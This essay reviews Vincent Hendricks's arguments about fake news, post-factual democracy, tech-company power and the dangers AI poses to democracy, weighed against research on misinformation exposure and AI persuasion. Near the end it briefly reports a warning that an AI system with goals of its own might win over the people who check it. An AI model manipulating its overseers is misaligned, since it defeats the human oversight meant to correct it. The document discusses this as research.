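Misinformation often combines several of these. In January 2017 the obscure Donbass News Agency reported that the United States was sending 3,600 tanks to Europe to prepare for war with Russia. The United States was strengthening its forces there, but the reported number of tanks was about twenty times too high. The story was shared some 40,000 times. In *Halbwahrheiten*, the literary scholar Nicola Gess uses this example to explain why half-truths are harder to fight than plain lies, because a rebuttal has to take the form "yes, but" and much of the audience hears only the "yes".

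The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguishes liars, who care about the truth because they want to hide it, from bullshitters, who say whatever serves their purpose. Hendricks and Vestergaard count much fake news as bullshit in this sense. A Macedonian teenager known as "Boris" earned more than $16,000 between August and November 2016 from two websites that published invented pro-Trump stories. The average wage in his country was $371 a month. He did not care who won the election or whether readers believed the stories once they had clicked.

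The scale is less orderly than it looks because it combines truth, sincerity and disguise in a single ranking. Fake news is at the bottom, and it includes an undeclared advertisement laid out like a newspaper article, even if every sentence in it is true. It is hard to see why that should be worse than a lie that helps to start a war. It would be clearer to ask separately whether a statement is true, whether the speaker believes it, and whether he is open about why he is making it. The disguised advertisement may fail only on the last point, and an honest person repeating a false rumour fails only on the first.

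Pedersen also complained that the authors never make clear what counts as a fact or who should verify it. *Reality Lost* partly answers this by saying that science, the courts and journalism establish the facts, while politicians and citizens argue about what to do with them. This division works well for questions such as the size of a crowd or a person's place of birth, but it helps less when experts disagree.

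### How facts lose their authority

The market for attention explains why misleading stories are profitable to supply, and Hendricks and Vestergaard turn to psychology to explain why people accept them. People tend to choose news sources that suit their politics and to look for reasons to dismiss the unwelcome facts they still encounter, a habit psychologists call motivated reasoning. In Kuklinski and colleagues' (2000) study of American welfare policy, the people with the strongest ideological views tended to be both the most mistaken about the facts and the most confident.

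After Trump's inauguration in 2017, researchers showed Americans photographs of the crowd there and of the much larger crowd at Obama's in 2009. Of Trump's supporters, 40% said the larger crowd was Trump's, and 15% said the smaller crowd was the bigger one. Hendricks and Vestergaard suggest that the 15% may have been telling a "blue lie", a lie on behalf of one's own side. If so, they could see which crowd was larger, and showing them the photographs again would not change their answer.

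Populism makes it easier to demand such loyalty. Following the political theorist Jan-Werner Müller, Hendricks and Vestergaard treat populism as a strategy that politicians on the left or the right can use. The populist claims that he alone speaks for the real people and that his opponents have betrayed them. Journalists and scientists who contradict him then look like part of the enemy camp. He may draw on real grievances, such as lost jobs or neglected regions, and he offers someone to blame for them.

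A conspiracy theory goes further. Its believers think that nothing happens by chance, everything is connected and nothing is as it seems. Real conspiracies such as Watergate do occur, and evidence can expose them. But a believer who takes every denial as part of the cover-up will count either a confession or a denial as support for the theory, so nothing anyone says can test it.

Widespread distrust of this kind weakens elections. Voters can hold a government to account only if they receive accurate reports of what it did, have good reason to trust those reports, and act on them at the polls. In a 2016 Gallup survey that the book reproduces, 51% of Democrats but only 14% of Republicans had at least a fair amount of trust in the mass media. A politician whose voters do not believe the newspapers loses little when the newspapers catch him lying. *Die Flucht ins Postfaktische*, an article in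 the German *Soziologiemagazin*, quotes Hendricks and Vestergaard's view that this is what is new, since liars no longer even need to hide their lies.

Misleading but politically opportune narratives can then become the basis for debate, decisions and legislation. The book calls this state post-factual democracy and warns against it. Hendricks and Vestergaard describe it as an ideal type, the sociologist Max Weber's term for a deliberately pure concept that no real society matches. The opposite extreme is technocracy, where experts settle even questions of value and leave citizens nothing to decide. Hendricks and Vestergaard do not consider that democratic either.

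Strictly speaking, then, no country can fully reach the post-factual state, which makes it hard to say when the warning has come true. Applying the definition to single decisions would help. In 2003, before Facebook existed, the United States invaded Iraq after its government had told the public that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction ready for use. The decision to invade seems to meet the definition, because both the debate and the decision were based on that opportune and misleading story.

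Calling a whole democracy post-factual would require evidence that such decisions had become normal and that voters had stopped punishing politicians for them. Hendricks and Vestergaard give striking examples but do not measure either change over time. Pedersen makes a related point when she recalls the long disputes over smoking, global warming and vaccines. Politicians have always used facts as weapons, and it is unclear how much the attention market has changed this.

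The sociologist Nils Kumkar explains the harm of "alternative facts" differently. According to *Blendgranaten der politischen Kommunikation*, a review of his book (Gess, 2023), he argues that they divert political debate from solutions to a problem people could otherwise identify clearly. For example, journalists who spent their time disproving the White House's claims about the inauguration crowd were not covering the new government's plans. This account fits the theory of political bubbles well, and it implies that a falsehood can do damage even if hardly anyone believes it.

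### How much misinformation people see

Research on exposure gives some reason to prefer that version of the argument. In *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (2024), Budak, Nyhan and colleagues reviewed the behavioural evidence and identified three common misconceptions: that the average person sees a lot of false and inflammatory content, that algorithms are largely responsible, and that social media are a primary cause of wider problems such as polarisation. They found that exposure is low on average and concentrated in a small fringe strongly motivated to look for such content. Grinberg and colleagues (2019) studied American voters on Twitter during the 2016 election and found that 1% of users accounted for 80% of the exposure to fake news sources. David Rothschild, an economist and one of Budak's co-authors, told Undark in *Are We Misinformed About Misinformation?* (2024)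 that people who go to YouTube for baking videos very rarely end up on Nazi websites.

These findings count against the parts of *Reality Lost* that treat a million page views or 40,000 shares as signs of a public overwhelmed by falsehood. A million views is a small number in a country of more than 300 million people, especially if the same enthusiasts return repeatedly. The findings also raise doubts about cause and effect, because if the people who see the most fake news went looking for it, their convictions probably came first.

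This objection applies much less to the theory of political bubbles. The theory's main examples are a candidate on every television channel, a law that ministers defended in public and a rumour that a celebrity repeated for years. Someone who never visited a fake news site would have come across all of them. Studies that count visits to unreliable websites miss misleading claims that politicians make on the evening news.

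Researchers also disagree about the extent of the problem. Scientific American describes a vigorous dispute, in which one commentary in *Nature* called online misinformation an even "bigger threat to democracy" than people think. *Misinformed about misinformation*, in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, adds that platforms have become less willing to share data with researchers, particularly in the Global South. Low exposure in the United States may therefore be a poor guide to exposure in other countries. In a survey from Kenya's 2017 election that Hendricks and Vestergaard cite, 90% of respondents said they had seen or heard false reports. The figure includes people who encountered even one such report, so it does not show how much of their news was false.

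The alarm about fake news may itself have been a political bubble. *News on fake news*, a study of 288 Danish news articles from two elections in 2019, found that the media built fake news up into a threat to national security, partly by anticipating attacks. If the attacks were rare, the subject got more attention than its substance justified, which is how Hendricks and Vestergaard define a bubble. Their book reports that Germany was largely spared in its 2017 election, although many people had feared the worst.

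## What Hendricks says AI does to democracy

Hendricks worries about AI, although the alarm about it could also turn out to be a bubble. He starts with ownership and then turns to falsehoods. In *The Ministry of Truth*, Hendricks and Mehlsen (2022) argue that a few technology companies control the forum where democracies debate. In *Olie og vand*, published in the Danish magazine RÆSON in April 2026, Hendricks and Mikkel Møller-Sørensen add that the same companies are gaining control of AI.

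### A public square with owners

In a 2022 podcast interview, Reimagining the Internet's *The Attention Economy with Vincent F. Hendricks and Camilla Mehlsen*, Hendricks said a public square should work like Denmark's roads, which the state owns so that every citizen has equal access to them. But a company that owns a public square answers to its shareholders and advertisers. The platforms have also begun to buy the undersea cables that carry the internet, which Hendricks compares to the owner of the traffic lights and billboards taking over the railway too.

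Mehlsen gave the plainer example of Elon Musk, who was trying to buy Twitter at the time and wanted to let Donald Trump back on. Hendricks saw a good argument for that, because voters had once elected Trump. Mehlsen objected that no single person should decide the matter. She recalled that Mark Zuckerberg had allowed Holocaust denial on Facebook and later changed his mind, with users having no say in either decision.

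Newspapers have had private owners for centuries, so private ownership alone cannot be the problem. But a newspaper's owner controls only what the paper prints, while a platform's owner also sets the rules for what readers may say to one another. The podcast's host, Ethan Zuckerman, pointed out that the old media gave women, migrants and people of colour little room. The age of newspapers therefore also fell short of Hendricks's ideal of a square with equal access for everyone. He named European public service broadcasting as a tradition to build on, because state support frees editors from chasing clicks. But broadcasters still choose who gets to speak, so they are an incomplete model for a forum where anyone can post.

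### The tech-industrial complex

Hendricks and Møller-Sørensen describe an alliance between Trump's political movement and seven companies: Microsoft, Apple, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Nvidia and Tesla. They call it the "tech-industrial complex", after the "military-industrial complex" that President Eisenhower warned Americans about in 1961. The companies bring money and an audience, and the government offers contracts and protection from regulators.

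Hendricks explains the companies' side of the bargain by their costs. Moderating posts, protecting privacy and obeying European rules are all expensive, so a platform earns more when it has to do less for each user. He compares this with what he calls the price of blood, the idea that a state is more autocratic the less it values its citizens' lives and autonomy. He thinks platforms that keep the cost of users and their data low are also moving towards autocracy. However, companies in many industries want weaker rules without wanting to end democracy.

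The companies' use of political influence is better evidence. Musk bought Twitter for 44 billion dollars, lifted Trump's suspension and gave about 130 million dollars to his campaign. He then led a government efficiency drive that could make cuts at the agencies regulating his companies. In January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that Meta would replace moderators in the United States with notes written by users. He also promised to work with Trump against foreign governments that, in his view, censor American companies.

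These people have been less united than the word "complex" suggests. Musk and Trump fell out in public in 2025 over Trump's budget. Hendricks and Møller-Sørensen explain this with Aristotle's friendship of utility, which lasts only while both sides gain from it. By the same reasoning, the other companies might desert Trump once he stops being useful or a different government offers them more.

Their other term, "technofeudal", comes from the economist Yanis Varoufakis, a former Greek finance minister. Feudal lords lived off rent from land that others worked, whereas capitalists owned machines and made a profit by selling goods in a market. According to Varoufakis, today's lords own "cloud capital", the networks and data centres that everyone else needs, and charge rent for access. Small businesses pay to reach their customers, and users work for nothing by supplying data. Hendricks and Møller-Sørensen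 conclude that capitalism is dying and that liberal democracy is dying as a result.

The comparison with feudalism explains why a shop that depends on Amazon has little bargaining power. It is less convincing as a claim that capitalism has ended. The same authors describe the companies racing one another to invest in AI, at a cost in 2026 equal to Sweden's economic output. Feudal lords with a secure hold on their land would have had no reason to compete like that. Users can also close their accounts, though they may lose touch with friends, whereas serfs could not legally leave.

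### From the technology to the harm

Hendricks and Møller-Sørensen briefly acknowledge that AI has considerable potential to produce knowledge, raise efficiency and drive innovation, then describe four dangers to liberal democracy.

One danger is manipulation. Language models can write a different message for every voter, and deepfakes (realistic AI-made recordings or pictures) can show a politician doing something that never happened. A campaign might promise a pensioner higher pensions and her grandson lower taxes, and let neither see what it told the other. Nobody could then point out that the promises conflict. Hendricks and Møller-Sørensen fear that the shared debate will break up in this way, and that people will lose trust in the media and in political institutions.

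They also fear the concentration of power. If a few companies hold the data and the most capable systems, governments come to depend on services they cannot inspect or replace. Ukraine depended in a similar way on Starlink, Musk's satellite network. In 2022 it asked to use Starlink over Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet, and Musk refused. Voters could not remove him, and Ukraine had no comparable network to use instead.

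However, their list of seven companies fits AI imperfectly. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven leading models, developed by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Only Google's parent company is on the list, though xAI is Musk's company. Anthropic and OpenAI rent much of their computing power from companies on the list, so the idea of cloud capital describes their position better than the list does.

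Surveillance is the danger that follows most directly from the attention economy, because platforms already collect the data. Hendricks's maxim is that "all data is credit information". Even a knitting pattern someone shares may help a company estimate what she is worth as a customer, patient, employee or voter. AI makes it easy to combine thousands of such traces into a score, which may also reflect her sex, race, religion or class. An insurer or a public authority can then treat her differently without telling her why. If she suspects this, she may stop going to demonstrations or reading certain things, even though nobody has forbidden either.

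Hendricks and Møller-Sørensen stress that democratic governments can also be tempted by surveillance. In 2019 Denmark's justice minister, Nick Hækkerup, argued that freedom requires security and that more surveillance therefore means more freedom. His argument ignores the freedom people lose by being watched. Turning the data a platform collects to sell advertising into a social credit system would still require someone to obtain the data, convert it into a score and attach consequences to that score, and legislators can restrict each of these steps.

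The remaining danger is that nobody answers for a mistake. Suppose a local authority buys a system that flags suspicious benefit claims, and it wrongly flags a single mother. The caseworker followed the system, the manager trusted the supplier, and the supplier says the authority made the decision. Voters can punish a bad decision only if they can find out who made it. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority used a risk-scoring algorithm and wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, shows that this is a real problem. The government resigned over it in January 2021, but responsibility took years to establish, and many families were ruined in the meantime.

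### The remedies, and a risk the book leaves out

In 2022 Hendricks and Mehlsen called for digital education from childhood to old age, new partnerships and legislation. Hendricks also proposed chronological feeds and friction, such as limits on scrolling. *Olie og vand* relies more on the state. It welcomes three EU laws: the Digital Services Act on platforms' duties to users, the Digital Markets Act on competition, and the AI Act. It also calls for Europe to depend less on American companies by building more of its own digital infrastructure, and mentions age limits on social media as a sign that Europe has begun to free itself.

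They consider the EU's fines too large for companies to write off as a cost of doing business, which seems optimistic. In December 2025 the EU fined X (formerly Twitter) 120 million euros for breaches that included withholding data from researchers. That is less than half a percent of what Musk paid for the platform. They concede that the EU has not yet stopped a few companies from taking over the public forum.

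Hendricks and Møller-Sørensen's last line of defence is constitutional: independent courts, a free press, parliamentary control and a public that believes in political equality. They offer it mainly against the "Dark Enlightenment", a movement around the blogger Curtis Yarvin and the philosopher Nick Land that would replace democracy with rule by something like a chief executive. Courts and parliaments could also limit surveillance and make someone answer for an algorithm's decisions. But elsewhere in the book, they describe an American president who governs largely by decree and whom the Supreme Court has shielded from prosecution. If they are right, constitutional checks must themselves be defended before anyone can rely on them to restrain AI.

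The book does not discuss superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) or the possibility of people losing control of AI systems. The authors give no reason, so it is unclear whether they consider these risks small or chose another subject. All the dangers they describe involve people who use AI badly or hide behind it. They cite Hendricks's 2024 RÆSON article on Generation Z and AI only for the idea that citizens have become users.

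### Whether AI can talk voters round

The claim about manipulation is the easiest of the four to test. In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), Simon, Altay and Mercier argued that such fears are overblown. People already have access to more misinformation than they could ever read, they argued, so a larger supply changes little unless demand also grows. More convincing misinformation adds little because a real photograph with a false caption already works. They also saw little evidence that tailoring messages to individuals makes them far more persuasive, and a tailored message must still reach its target. Simon and Altay still thought the fears overblown in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), after the many elections of 2024.

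These arguments apply best to posts and advertisements that people scroll past. A chatbot can answer objections, and researchers have recently run experiments to test how much difference that makes. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people in Britain to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100. Participants then had a written conversation, typically about 14 minutes long, with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, and rated the policy again. A comparison group instead chatted with an AI about something non-political.

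Some of the human opponents had finished at the top of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. Others were elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policies themselves and were paid to research them. Most of them returned after about eight hours of coaching, during which they could practise against the AI that had beaten them.

| Persuader | Shift towards the policy, in points, relative to the comparison group |
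|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Top performers from the tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI held to human speed and message length | about 9.7 |
| AI without limits | about 13 to 14 |

Of the people who had opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various groups of humans. In another part of the study, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children, which suggests that participants weren't just moving a slider to be polite.

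The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' pace and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. This supports what Hendricks and Møller-Sørensen say about mass production but offers little evidence for their emphasis on individual targeting. Other experiments have likewise found that tailoring a political message adds little to a good generic one.

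Hackenburg and colleagues measured these shifts in opinion at the end of the conversation. If the shifts fade quickly, a campaign would need to reach voters shortly before they vote, or contact them repeatedly.

Reaching voters is a separate problem from persuading them. Chen and colleagues found in two survey experiments with 19,145 participants that leading models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. But the earlier *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between receiving a message and accepting it. If 2% of voters agree to a long chat with a campaign's bot and each moves 13 points, the average shift across all voters is about a quarter of a point. An advertisement that moves people by 1 point but reaches 60% of voters has more than twice the effect.

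A company that runs a popular chatbot does not have this problem, because hundreds of millions of people already talk to such systems every week. Its owner could have the chatbot quietly promote the owner's politics while it helps people with recipes and tax returns, which raises fears of both manipulation and concentrated power.

It is uncertain how well that would work. In the British experiments on opinion, each persuasive conversation was about one policy, whereas a chatbot with a hidden purpose could argue for a policy only when the subject came up, and not too forcefully. Its owner would also risk a scandal. Choosing which subjects a chatbot raises or which news it leaves out might be an easier way to influence people, though the experiments did not test this. It would also be closer to the power over attention that Hendricks has described since *Reality Lost*.

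These experiments also do not test deepfakes, or whether people who know that fakes exist stop trusting genuine recordings, or whether private conversations with machines erode shared public debate. The claims about surveillance and about responsibility for algorithmic decisions do not depend on persuasion, so they would stand even if no chatbot ever changed a vote. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that an AI system with goals of its own might win over the people whose job is to check it, a danger missing from *Olie og vand*.

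Research also offers some evidence on how to protect people from persuasive chatbots. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested disclosure on 60 British policy issues on which AI had proved especially persuasive. Before the chat, some participants saw a card disclosing the chatbot's persuasive purpose and its exact instructions. The card reduced the chatbot's effect on every issue, by an estimated 2 points or more, whereas a label made little difference. A law that requires only a label may therefore achieve little. Disclosure also depends on an honest operator or a regulator who can check the instructions. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that brief instruction helps too, which is encouraging for the digital education Mehlsen wants.
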